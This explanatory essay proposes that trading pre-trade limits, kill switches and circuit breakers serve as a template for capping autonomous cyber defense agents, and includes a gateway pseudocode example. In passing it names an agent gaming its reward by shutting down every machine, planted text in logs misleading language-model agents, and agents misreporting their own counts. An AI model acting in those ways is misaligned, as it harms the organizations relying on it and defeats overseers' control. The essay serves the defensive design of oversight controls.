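# Pre-trade risk limits as a template for constraining autonomous cyber defense agents

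## What trading risk limits and cyber defense agents are

A pre-trade risk limit is a fixed rule that a computer checks before an order to buy or sell reaches a market. If the order breaks the rule, the computer rejects it. Trading firms, brokers and exchanges run these checks on shares, options and futures. As a backup, they use two blunter controls. A kill switch stops a trading program and cancels its open orders, and a circuit breaker automatically pauses trading when a price moves too far. These controls developed because programs place orders faster than people can read them. Professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator.

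An autonomous cyber defense agent is software that detects attacks on a computer network and takes defensive actions without a person approving each one. It might disconnect a laptop from the office network or lock an employee's account. Security staff call this containment, which means cutting off a machine, an account or part of the network so that an attack cannot spread. Sometimes the software responds to a false positive, a harmless event misclassified as an attack, and the containment itself causes damage.

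### An order on its way to the exchange

Suppose a hedge fund's program decides to buy 300 shares at $20 each. EU law treats this as algorithmic trading if a computer sets any parameter of the order other than where to send it, such as the timing or price. ESMA notes that this applies even if a trader has to approve the order before it goes out.

The fund's own software runs the first checks. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, starts with a maximum order size, or fat-finger limit. A price tolerance rejects orders priced too far from the current market. A maximum intraday position is an exposure limit that caps how much the fund may hold at any moment of the day. This check has to count orders that have been sent but not yet filled, since all of them might fill. FIA also recommends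 that the size check fail closed, which means blocking activity when something is missing. If nobody has set a limit for an instrument, the system should refuse the order.

Unless the fund is a member of the exchange, it needs a broker to send its order there. The order travels under the broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for everything that trades under it. So the order first passes through the broker's gateway, where a computer checks it against that customer's limits. Some customers connect directly to the exchange, and the broker then sets their limits in a tool that the exchange provides. Some brokers used to let fast customers send orders straight to the exchange with no checks, an arrangement known as "naked" access. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) adopted its Market Access Rule largely to end this practice.

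The exchange also applies its own limits to the order. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the handbook of Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, requires trading venues to use price collars and to cap the value and volume of a single order. The fund's 300 shares may therefore face much the same size check three times. FIA defends the repetition by arguing that each party's check has a different purpose. The fund applies its own risk appetite, the broker enforces a limit it agreed after reviewing the customer, and the exchange aims to keep an outsized order from distorting the price for everyone.

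A kill switch applies to a participant rather than to a single order. Once someone activates it, the participant cannot enter new orders and the system cancels those still waiting, although some versions allow orders that reduce risk. The fund, broker and exchange can each have one, and the fund should not be able to override the broker's. FIA regards the switch as a last resort that depends on human judgment, and suggests that good pre-trade limits at every level may make it redundant. Exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, which automatically tries to cancel a firm's waiting orders when its connection drops. FIA wants this to be optional because losing all their orders at once increases risk for some firms.

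Circuit breakers operate at the exchange and halt trading in a product for everyone, regardless of who caused the problem. The shortest pauses respond to a price move within a few seconds and last about as long. The mechanisms that FIA calls circuit breakers proper measure price moves over a longer period, such as a rolling hour. They trigger on larger moves (FIA's example is 5% or more of the previous settlement price) and halt the market for minutes. The best-known case for circuit breakers is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US prices fell more than 5% in minutes and soon recovered.

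### What the rules oblige firms to block

The Market Access Rule is formally SEC Rule 15c3-5, and its text stands at *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). A broker with market access must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold;
- erroneous orders, meaning those outside appropriate price or size parameters, either one at a time or over a short period;
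- orders that appear to be duplicates;
- orders in securities that the customer or broker may not trade, or that fail some other legal condition for entry.

In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff explain that "credit" here refers to customers' trading and "capital" to the broker's own. They also explain that the rule covers every order, whether a trader typed it or a program generated it. The rule sets no dollar threshold. The broker picks one and should be ready to show why it chose that number and how the number limits its exposure.

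How strict a threshold is depends on how the broker counts orders as well as on the dollar amount. Suppose a customer with a $1,000,000 threshold has $600,000 of unfilled orders at exchanges and sends another for $500,000. A broker that counted only completed trades would calculate no exposure and let the order through. The SEC told brokers to count orders entered, which brings the total to $1,100,000, so the gateway rejects the new one. The SEC partly accommodated commenters who wanted the looser method by letting brokers discount waiting orders by the likelihood that they will trade, provided they keep checking that their models are accurate. A broker may also divide the threshold among exchanges. In the SEC's example, $1,000,000 becomes $200,000 at each of five exchanges, and the customer cannot use spare room at one to trade more at another.

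The European Union's list is more specific. It comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6 and which fills in the detail of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets. Firms that trade by algorithm must apply four pre-trade limits to all financial instruments:

- **Price:** collars that block or cancel orders outside set price parameters.
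- **Order value:** a cap on the money value of an order.
- **Order volume:** a cap on its size in units.
- **Message rate:** a cap on how many submissions, changes and cancellations the firm sends.

A fifth control in the same article, the repeated-execution throttle, is the most relevant to autonomous agents. The firm must count how many times a strategy has run, and after a preset number of repetitions the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on. The throttle applies even if no single order was bad, on the assumption that someone should check a program that has done the same thing many times without review. RTS 6 also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders, and monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of an event.

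FIA says the message cap should never reject a cancellation. If it did, a firm whose program had flooded the market could not withdraw its own orders. A designer of limits for defense agents would have to decide which of the agent's actions need the same exemption, and restoring a wrongly isolated machine is the obvious candidate.

Having pre-trade controls does not guarantee that they work well. ESMA reports that a 2024 supervisory exercise found most EU investment firms had built them into their trading, but that practice varied and was "not always robust". In the United States, Knight Capital, a large broker, agreed in 2013 to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges that it had violated the Market Access Rule, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

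### An alert on its way to a defensive action

Suppose a sensor on an office laptop reports a program reading stored passwords, and a minute later the laptop opens connections to a dozen file servers it has never contacted before. After this detection, a defense agent gathers the related events, judges whether they amount to an attack and picks a response. It then acts, usually by sending a command to another tool, such as the laptop's security software, the directory that holds user accounts or a firewall. Cyber Defense Magazine (2026), a trade publication, divides the mechanical part of this process into correlation, confirmation, playbook selection and execution, and argues that an agent can cut the time these steps take from minutes to seconds.

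Most of the research effort has gone into detection. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of autonomous cyber defense with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The study drew on two literature reviews and 23 interviews. In the literature on reinforcement learning, a training method described below, it found five times as many applications to detecting attacks as to responding to them. The study argued that this emphasis was backwards, citing HermeticWiper, malicious software that Russia launched against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion to make computers unusable. Engineers analyzed it and published ways to recognize it within hours, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later.

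CSET's definition of autonomous cyber defense covers hardening systems, managing the network, detecting threats, and responding and recovering, all "without direct human tasking". It stops at the edge of the organization's own network, which rules out striking back at the attacker. Within that edge the typical actions run roughly from mild to severe:

| Action | What the agent does | Who feels it |
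|---|---|---|
| Watch | Collects more data from a machine or account | As a rule, nobody |
| Throttle | Slows a connection or caps its traffic | Users of that service, as delay |
| Isolate a host | Cuts one machine off from the network | Its user, or everyone who depends on it if it is a server |
| Revoke an account | Ends the account's sessions and blocks new logins | One person, on every system they use |
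| Cut a segment | Blocks traffic into and out of part of the network | Everyone and everything inside it |

The order is only a rule of thumb, because an action's blast radius, the set of systems and users it can affect, depends on the target. Isolating the server that handles everybody's logins does far more harm than revoking an intern's account. eSecurity Planet's *Autonomous AI Defense*, a trade-press article that favors more autonomy, recommends that security teams let the software fix low-risk assets on its own but have a person approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems.

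The comparison with trading is weaker here because cyber defense actions are much more varied. An order has a few fields, and a gateway can check each against a numerical limit. On a network, changing any configurable setting on any device is a potential action. In a small example from CSET, ten computers, each with ten programs that each have ten security settings, give a thousand possible actions, about three times the most that a player ever has in the board game Go. These actions also don't naturally pass through one point. The laptop's security software, the account directory and the firewall each take commands through their own interface, so an organization that wants a single gateway like the ones used in trading has to build it.

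### Playbooks, trained agents and language models

What people sell or study under the name of autonomous defense comes in three rather different forms.

The oldest is the fixed playbook, a script that a person wrote in advance. For example, if a sensor reports a certain kind of malware on a workstation, the script isolates the workstation and opens a ticket. A reviewer can read the script and know what it will do, but it may not respond to an attack its author did not foresee. Strictly speaking, a playbook is automated rather than autonomous, because it takes only the actions its author specified. It can still isolate a thousand machines if they all meet the triggering condition.

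Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent takes an action in a simulated network, called a gym, and a reward function scores the result. Another program then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. In the second CAGE challenge, a public competition for such agents, the network had thirteen computers. The defender could monitor, clean infected machines or set up decoys, for a total of 158 possible actions, of which the winning entry considered 36. CSET notes that an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems may succeed by turning them all off. That agent would get a perfect score, but a cap on how many machines it could shut down in an hour would catch the fault without anyone having to understand its strategy.

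By 2026 these agents were still hard to move from the laboratory to real networks. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) write that the agents can make tactical choices quickly, such as picking a containment action or adjusting firewall rules. But simulators tend to show the defender the whole network, while real defenders get partial, noisy and often late information. The agents also have a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so they must be retrained to handle a network of a different size or use a new defensive action.

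Because a language model has learned from large amounts of text, an agent built on one can read an alert and the surrounding logs, query other tools and write the command that carries out its decision. It can work on a new network without retraining. But it has no fixed list of actions. It can attempt anything its connected tools and permissions allow, in combinations that nobody listed beforehand. This makes action limits (caps on what an agent may do in one step, in a set period or in total before a person reviews it) harder to write than for the CAGE network, where the 158 possible moves can be listed in a table.

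CSET concluded in 2023 that nobody had yet deployed an autonomous cyber defense system operationally. That finding is now out of date, at least with regard to what is on the market. In January 2026 the security company AgileBlue announced agents that, according to its spokesperson Dunlavey (2026) in *AgileBlue Launches Agentic AI Agents to Advance Autonomous Security Operations*, judge for themselves whether activity is a real threat and then contain it. AgileBlue calls the product "agentic", a word that Dotterrer and colleagues note has come to mean systems driven by language models. The announcement does not show how many customers let the product act alone, and many seem not to. Cyber Defense Magazine wrote in June 2026 that many organizations had been slow to adopt autonomous response, mainly for fear that a false positive would disrupt the business. In May the cybersecurity agencies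 of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had issued joint guidance on adopting agentic AI securely, and Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity* still treats it as an open question whether an agent should disable accounts or quarantine systems without approval. The situation in late 2026 is probably that playbooks are routine, language-model agents are on sale and act alone mostly where a mistake would do little harm, and agents trained purely by reinforcement learning remain largely a research subject.

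### Harm that outruns review

With all these programs, as with the trading program, harm can build up before a person can review it. In the SEC's example, an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20, will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million if staff take two minutes to notice. Each order is worth only $6,000 and might look unremarkable on its own. There is no equally tidy example for cyber defense, but by the same arithmetic, an agent that wrongly isolated one machine a second would cut off 120 machines in two minutes.

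Requiring human approval for every action would solve this, but it would also remove the reason for having the agent, which, as CSET observes, "loses its speed advantage" if it must wait at every step. Dotterrer and colleagues call a wider version of this problem the control deficit, a growing gap between what agents can do and the means of using them responsibly. They think the gap sustains itself. Operators do not trust agents they cannot interpret or secure, so organizations hold back on deploying them, and policymakers never get the operating experience they need to write sensible rules. Meanwhile, attackers adopt the same technology and shorten the time available. This account is plausible, but it rests on three months of weekly discussions among the authors and a reading of the literature, and includes no measurements.

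It may also overstate how often speed rules out human review. Several of CSET's interviewees warned that cyber operations would outpace human capacity, but others pointed out that copying large files takes time and that even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. In those cases a person can still review the agent's decision before it acts.

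## The case for copying the trading controls

When an attack moves too fast for a person to review the agent's decisions, one answer is to limit the agent the way brokers limit trading programs. The main argument for this is that a limit can cap the damage from a decision even if nobody understands it. To hold an agent to 200 isolated machines at a time, a gateway needs only the number already isolated and the number in the new request. The cap holds whether the agent has found a real intruder, misread a log or followed a badly written detection rule.

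Such a check is deterministic, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same alert each time, and no one can test it on every alert it might receive. Engineers can test the gateway much more thoroughly because it only compares a few numbers. 11/11 AI's *Execution Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Infrastructure*, a vendor's white paper, says that a control layer of this kind governs what an agent does rather than how it thinks.

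In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) objects to using a second language model as the checker, because it might block 99.9% of forbidden trades and still leave a gap. If its errors are random, a program that keeps retrying a forbidden trade will get it through about once in a thousand attempts. Rashie instead proposes a gateway that intercepts each of the agent's requests, adds facts such as how much capital is available, and forwards the request only if Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms that the action satisfies every rule. Rashie assumes that an attacker may have compromised the model. The delay should be tiny, since Amazon's cloud division averaged 5 microseconds for a Lean check in an access-control system. The weak point is the translation of the firm's plain-English policies into formal rules, which another AI model does, because an action can satisfy a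 mistranslated rule and still violate the policy. A simple cap on how many machines an agent may isolate largely avoids this problem, because anyone can read it.

A gateway that counts machines also protects against some kinds of deception. A defense agent that runs on a language model has to read logs, emails and file names, and an intruder may have written some of them. The gateway never reads that text, so the text can't affect its decisions.

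This guarantee holds only if every containment action goes through the gateway, the agent cannot change the limit, and the quantity being counted tracks the harm reasonably well. The organization then knows the worst case before it turns the agent on, which matters because fear of false positives is a large part of why many organizations have held back from using such agents.

### Proposals from outside cyber defense

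The best-known versions of this idea concern weapons or AI agents in general. Applying them to agents that defend networks is a fairly small extrapolation.

Phil Venables was chief information security officer at Goldman Sachs for 17 years and later the first to hold that job at Google Cloud. In Alice's *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, a podcast interview, Venables says that companies still have to build deterministic controls outside both the model and the agent. Venables compares these to the independent checks, such as circuit breakers, that banks run in high-frequency trading, where programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. The checks detect when an algorithm is "going off the rails" and block it. Venables argues that companies never relied entirely on their employees behaving correctly but built access controls and transaction rules into the systems those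 employees used, and that they should do the same for agents.

Venables calls this moving controls "down" into the platform. If a payments system enforces its own limits, they apply equally to an agent the company built, one it bought and one it didn't expect. The interview's examples are payments and stock ordering. Venables also discusses agents that do security work, several of them made by start-ups that Venables's firm invests in, but doesn't apply the trading comparison to them. The comparison seems to fit them well, since many organizations will buy their defense agents and have little say in how the vendor trains them.

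*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), contains the most detailed proposal for circuit breakers. It considers the possibility that very capable AI will first appear as a large group of ordinary agents trading services with one another, and proposes that those agents operate inside a controlled market. An automatic system would monitor for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources, and respond in tiers. It might start by raising transaction costs or limiting the request rate for a few fast-moving agents, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

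The tiers carry over naturally to network defense. The mildest response would slow containment triggered by one detection rule, a stronger one would suspend the agent at one office, and the last would pause automatic containment everywhere. Tomašev and colleagues also generalize the argument from ignorance, suggesting that regulating visible interactions between agents may be easier than aligning the opaque internal workings of a single system. Their paper proposes a design for the circuit breakers but reports no trial of them.

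The military proposal is more ambitious and less practical. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's essay *Preventing a flash war*, by two current or former soldiers and a mathematician, starts from the 2010 Flash Crash and warns that opposing military AI systems could escalate a skirmish into a war before commanders understood what was happening. It proposes an "escalation metric" that might combine the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would require every side to build in a circuit breaker that pauses or scales back offensive action when the metric rises too fast. Surveillance would continue during the pause so that commanders could see what was happening.

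The essay concedes that a stock exchange can halt its own market, while a battlefield has no central authority. It also concedes that an aggressor might win objectives while staying below the threshold, and accepts some tactical defeats to avoid a wider war. A company's network is much closer to the exchange in one respect, because the company owns the network and can make its agents use a gateway without negotiating a treaty. But the company has an enemy, as an army does, and the exchange's halt was designed mainly for a market in disorder. The idea of leaving surveillance on is worth copying directly. A halted defense agent can keep collecting data and raising alerts, but not isolate anything.

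Financial authorities are considering similar controls for AI in their own field. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, lists caps on the volume or value of payments from agent-controlled wallets, and powers prepared in advance to deny agents service in high-risk situations. It points out that regulators could relax such rules if fears proved exaggerated. That flexibility suits a new technology, and an organization could likewise start a defense agent with a low cap and raise it as the agent builds a track record. By July 2026 the Bank was exploring kill switches for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

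*Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay by meelod, comes closest to network defense, briefly mentioning a security agent that triages thousands of alerts. A person probably can't inspect every step, so meelod looks to fast markets, where people keep control by setting limits, approving strategies, handling exceptions and changing the system after a failure. People still make decisions under this approach, which answers the complaint that limits remove them from the process. An analyst who decides in advance that no agent may isolate more than 200 machines has time to think about that decision, and may not really be deciding anything when clicking "approve" on the 900th alert of a shift.

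### Evidence from simulated AI traders

The best evidence that external limits can restrain language-model agents comes from a market simulation. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first gave three language models a stock position and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything, and they did the same when shown the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then filled a simulated market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the way these models did.

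With 400 agents, the fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Even without deception, 400 agents running a model that sells when prices fall deepened the drop in a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

Two controls removed both effects: an automatic halt that froze orders without consulting the language model, and hard loss limits outside the model. This held across 15 variations of the simulation's settings. Neither control required the agents to recognize that the headline was fake. Limit Up-Limit Down, the price-based pause that US exchanges use for individual stocks, did much worse and didn't trigger in any of 300 headline runs.

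That contrast suggests that some trading controls are better models than others. In this simulation, controls on the agents' own orders and losses worked, and a pause triggered by the stock's price did not. On a network, that favors a cap on agents' actions at the gateway over an alarm triggered only after services fail. However, both the market and the controls were simulated, and isolating a computer, unlike selling a stock, doesn't push down a price that other agents then react to.

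Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described a halt that worked without waiting for the language model. Code was available for seven of the designs, and none of the seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. None of those releases contained code for executing orders, so this is weaker evidence about commercial products than it might seem, but it still shows how easily designers leave such limits out.

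*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that trade options, whose losses can far exceed the original stake. It recommends applying the Market Access Rule's filters between the agent and the broker, and limiting position sizes and daily losses in code that the model cannot rewrite. None of the systems it scored enforces a check on where information came from, and eight only instruct the model to be careful. It adds that defenses against planted instructions don't stop accurate text from shifting a model's judgment, so checks on the order itself remain necessary. A genuine log entry can likewise lead a defense agent to the wrong conclusion, and only a limit on the agent's actions will contain the result.

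### Each control and its counterpart

Most of the trading controls have a fairly direct equivalent for a defense agent:

| Trading control | Counterpart on a network |
|---|---|
| Maximum order size | A cap on how many assets (machines, accounts or segments) one action may affect |
| Position limit | A cap on the total assets isolated at one time |
| Message rate | A cap on actions per minute |
| Price collar | A plausibility check against information from outside the agent |
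| Repeated-execution throttle | A detection rule loses its power to trigger containment after a set number of uses |
| Kill switch | The agent can start nothing new, and the gateway discards its queued commands |
| Circuit breaker | All automatic containment pauses when a measured quantity crosses a threshold |
| Drop copy | A log that the agent cannot alter |

A cap on each action does little without a cap on the total. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a simulator for testing controls on trading agents, gives the example of a gate that rejects an order for 60 lots (a lot is a standard trading unit) but accepts six orders for 10 lots at the same price, because it checks each order separately. A cap on the total quantity waiting in the market closes that gap. Similarly, an agent limited to isolating 10 machines per command can still isolate 10,000 by issuing 1,000 commands. *TradeGauntlet* adds that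 the value of a total cap depends partly on how much legitimate trading it prevents, and a defender would likewise have to consider how much containment a cap prevents.

The rate cap instead gives someone time to notice a problem, but it doesn't limit the eventual total. The designer has to set it together with the cap on each action, since 20 actions a minute at 10 machines each is 200 machines a minute.

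The price collar is the hardest control to copy because it relies on a recent market price, and isolating a laptop has no market price. meelod makes a similar point about AI systems generally, which may have no obvious "price band" to trip. A defender needs some other reference that doesn't depend on the agent's own judgment. One candidate is the share of machines that a detection rule matches. If a rule written to catch a rare piece of malware suddenly matches half the company's machines, the rule is probably faulty. Another is a second sensor, so that the gateway could refuse to isolate a server unless the firewall and the server's own security software both detect a problem. These checks are cruder than a price collar and will sometimes be wrong about a fast-spreading attack, but the numerical caps work without them.

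A drop copy is a duplicate record of a firm's orders and trades that goes to a separate system, usually so that risk staff can check the firm's position without relying on the trading program. The gateway has to produce the network version, because an agent that keeps its own records may get them wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose an append-only log with hashed, chained entries. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and each entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The gateway should also use this log, or data from the security tools themselves, to count the isolated machines, because a cap on that number can't be relied on if the agent reports its own total.

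The kill switch works slightly better on a network than in trading in one way. A trading firm that uses one still holds whatever it has already bought and must sell it at whatever price it can get. On a network, the switch leaves some machines isolated, but staff can usually reconnect them with a command, although they can't recover the work people lost in the meantime.

### The gateway check

The core of the gateway fits in a few lines. In this version each host (a computer on the network) has a weight, which is 1 unless someone has set it higher:

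```
CHECK(action, hosts, rule):
    append the request to the log         # agent cannot edit it
    if action is "release":
        return FORWARD                    # undoing has no cap
    if kill switch is on, or any host has no weight:
        return REJECT                     # fail closed
    if number of hosts > MAX_PER_ACTION:
        return REJECT                     # order size
    if actions in last 60 seconds >= MAX_PER_MINUTE:
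        return REJECT                     # message rate
    if hosts matched by rule > MAX_MATCHED:
        return REJECT                     # price collar
    if isolated + weight of hosts > MAX_ISOLATED:
        return REJECT                     # position limit
    isolated = isolated + weight of hosts # before confirmation
    return FORWARD
```

The order of the last two steps comes from trading, where the SEC told brokers to count orders entered and not just completed trades. The gateway adds a host to the total as soon as it forwards the command, without waiting for the host to confirm that it is offline. It subtracts the host only after confirming that the host is back online. The gateway must also handle requests one at a time, because two requests that arrive together could otherwise both pass when there is room for only one.

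All the agents on a network have to share one running total. If a company buys agents from five vendors and each comes with its own cap of 200 hosts, together they can isolate 1,000.

Releases are exempt from the caps, just as FIA wants cancellations to be exempt from message limits. However, an attacker who controls the agent could use this exemption to reconnect infected machines. A cautious designer might let staff release hosts freely but cap the agent's releases separately.

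Repeated rejections should also be investigated. In the interview with Alice, Venables says that if a system continually rejects what an agent tries to do, "you can't just keep rejecting it", and someone has to find out whether the problem is the agent's permissions or its behavior. A burst of rejections is a good trigger for a circuit breaker.

### A faulty rule on a network of 10,000 hosts

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 hosts and a defense agent that can isolate 100 of them a second, one per action. One morning, with no attack under way, the agent receives a faulty detection rule that matches every host.

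With no limit, the agent isolates all the company's computers in 100 seconds. If staff take two minutes to notice, as in the SEC's example of a malfunctioning trading algorithm, the last computer will already have been offline for 20 seconds.

With one added control, a cap of 2% on isolated hosts, the agent reaches the limit of 200 hosts after two seconds, and the gateway rejects every further request. The other 9,800 hosts stay online. The cap works even if nobody notices that the rule is faulty and the agent is still fully confident that the company is under severe attack.

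How well the cap works depends heavily on what the gateway counts. If hosts take five seconds to confirm that they are offline and the gateway counts only confirmed ones, its total doesn't reach 200 until the seventh second. By then the agent has sent 700 commands, enough to take 7% of hosts offline despite the 2% cap.

With the other controls, the agent would isolate fewer than 200 hosts. Under a limit of 20 actions a minute, it could isolate 20 hosts almost immediately and would have isolated 40 just before staff notice at the two-minute mark. It would need about nine minutes to reach the cap. A plausibility check that rejects any rule matching more than 100 hosts would prevent all the isolations if the gateway had the number of matching hosts in advance. If the matches came in one at a time, the check would stop the agent after one second.

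The repeated-execution throttle may be the best fit for this kind of fault. If it disables a rule after 50 isolations until an analyst turns the rule back on, the faulty rule stops after half a second, leaving 150 of the 200 isolations allowed by the 2% cap for rules that work. With the cap alone, the faulty rule uses up the entire allowance, and the agent can't contain a real intruder who arrives that morning.

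So far the cap has counted every host equally, which is a serious flaw. Say the company has 9,900 desktops and laptops, 90 ordinary servers and 10 critical servers that handle things like logins. A cap of 200 hosts would let the agent isolate all 100 servers and 100 laptops. Only 2% of hosts would be offline, but hardly anyone could work without the servers.

Weights fix this by making important hosts use up more of the cap. Give each desktop or laptop 1 point, each ordinary server 10 and each critical server 100, and set the cap at 200 points. The number of hosts that the faulty rule can take offline now depends on which ones the agent reaches first:

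| Hosts the agent reaches first | Points used | Hosts isolated | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops and laptops only | 200 × 1 | 200 | 2 seconds |
| 1 critical server, 5 ordinary servers, then laptops | 100 + 50 + 50 | 56 | 0.56 seconds |
| Critical servers | 2 × 100 | 2 | 0.02 seconds |

The agent can never have more than two critical servers or 20 ordinary ones isolated at once. If losing even two critical servers would be unacceptable, the company can give each a weight of 201. Each would then exceed the cap on its own, so only a person could isolate it. The weights here are guesses, and choosing good ones for a real network is much harder because the harm from isolating a server depends on what else relies on it.

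## The case that such limits would weaken a defender

The company with the faulty rule had no intruder on its network that morning, so every isolation the cap blocked would have been a mistake. During a real attack, the same cap might block isolations that the company badly needs. Some critics of the trading comparison argue that trading controls depend on an exchange's authority over everyone in the market, which a defender doesn't have over an attacker. Others argue that defenders already work under constraints that attackers don't have, and that a fixed cap would add another.

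### Scharre's "flash war"

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, accepts much of the comparison. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he describes how regulators used circuit breakers to manage flash crashes in trading. But he writes that "battlefields lack these fail-safes" and that a "flash war" would be disastrous.

In a flash war, automated systems on two sides react to each other so quickly that the conflict escalates before people can intervene. Defense One's 2015 essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* gives a harmless example of such a loop. Two Amazon booksellers used pricing programs. The first program charged 1.27059 times the second's price, and the second charged 0.9983 times the first's. Each full round raised the price by about 27%, and a textbook on flies eventually cost $23.6 million.

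The essay then describes a hypothetical case of the same loop between two countries' networks. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information. B's defenses automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's systems, A's defenses retaliate, and the exchange spreads to new networks. Staff in either country could switch off their own counterattacks, but the country that stopped first would be exposed to the other's attacks.

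In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Scharre says that war has "no rough way to call timeout". Scharre also describes an arms race in speed. If one military automates its decisions, its rivals may feel they have to follow even if the decisions are bad, much as trading firms had to keep up with faster competitors. Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how it would work in practice.

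Scharre would like war to have circuit breakers but thinks it can't have them. The stronger claim, that limits weaken whoever adopts them, follows only when one side adopts them alone.

### What an exchange has and a network under attack lacks

When an exchange halts a stock, the firm with the faulty program stops trading it, and so do the rivals who might have profited from the mistake. A company that pauses its defense agent can't pause the intruder, who can continue the attack while the agent is stopped.

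US exchanges can also cancel erroneous trades made at prices clearly out of line with the market, as they did after the 2010 Flash Crash. A defender can reverse some of its own mistakes, for example by reconnecting a laptop, but it can't make an intruder return stolen files. A cap reduces wrongful isolations but risks letting a real attack continue, which is often harder to undo.

Finally, the Market Access Rule covers every broker with market access, so a careful broker doesn't lose customers to a competitor that offers faster, unchecked orders. But an intruder follows no rules, and the defender usually doesn't know which accounts the intruder controls. Limits handicap the defender mainly when the gateway rejects a correct containment action.

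### From warring states to one company

Much of the flash war argument doesn't apply to a company that defends only its own network. A flash war requires two systems that attack each other, and an agent that isolates its owner's laptops doesn't attack anyone. The argument would apply in full if the company let its agent hack back.

A smaller loop could still form inside the network, like the one between the two booksellers' programs. One agent might isolate a login server, and a second agent, from another vendor, might mistake the resulting failures for sabotage and isolate more machines. But the company owns both agents and can stop them together, while Scharre says nobody can do this in a war.

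The argument also applies more strongly to circuit breakers than to pre-trade limits. A halt protects an exchange partly because it applies to everyone, whereas a trading firm can cap its own program's position whatever its rivals do. Likewise, a company can cap its agent at 200 isolated hosts without an intruder's cooperation. The distinction is imperfect, because an agent that reaches the cap can't isolate any more hosts, which in effect halts only the defender.

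Scharre's closest parallel to a defense agent is the automated air and missile defense on US Navy warships. Countries have had such systems since at least the 1980s, because several missiles may arrive too quickly for a crew to respond to each. Once people switch on the automatic mode, the system detects and shoots down threats itself. Scharre accepts this as a narrow area where people can't approve every action, but points out that militaries have rarely used these modes in combat and that Patriot air defense systems caused friendly-fire incidents in 2003. In larger automated battles, Scharre imagines commanders as coaches on the sidelines, who can change a system's parameters but can't intervene in real time. An action limit on a cyber defense agent is one such parameter.

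Scharre also points out that a commander can tell soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. The equivalent instruction for a network might be "stop the attack without breaking the business", and no numerical cap can express that. But Scharre isn't confident that an AI system would understand such an instruction either.

The structural argument therefore depends on whether trading halts helped because they stopped everyone at once, and whether limits on individual firms worked without a market-wide halt behind them. It also depends on how much an intruder can do while the agent is paused. If the intruder can do very little, it matters less that the intruder doesn't have to stop.

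### The handicap that defenders already have

The argument about speed starts from a fairly well-supported claim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on network defense, borrows this maxim from security researcher Halvar Flake in *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 21, 2026).

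*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's reasoning that attackers get clear signals of success. Their exploit works, or their malware "calls home", and automated tools are good at pursuing goals like these. Defensive work often has no such signal. If nothing happens after a firewall change, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

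Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack may achieve nothing, but defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad patch can take down the connection that remote staff use. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a defensive action that does the same. Many delays have nothing to do with technology. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the post, mentions the wait for a budget to replace an old server, and for approval of a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break.

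Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", but does not call for removing limits. Because the potential harm is so great, Chismon wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it, and recommends starting with low-risk uses such as summarizing threat intelligence for analysts. The NCSC has also urged organizations to restrict what their AI agents can do and to plan for an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*.

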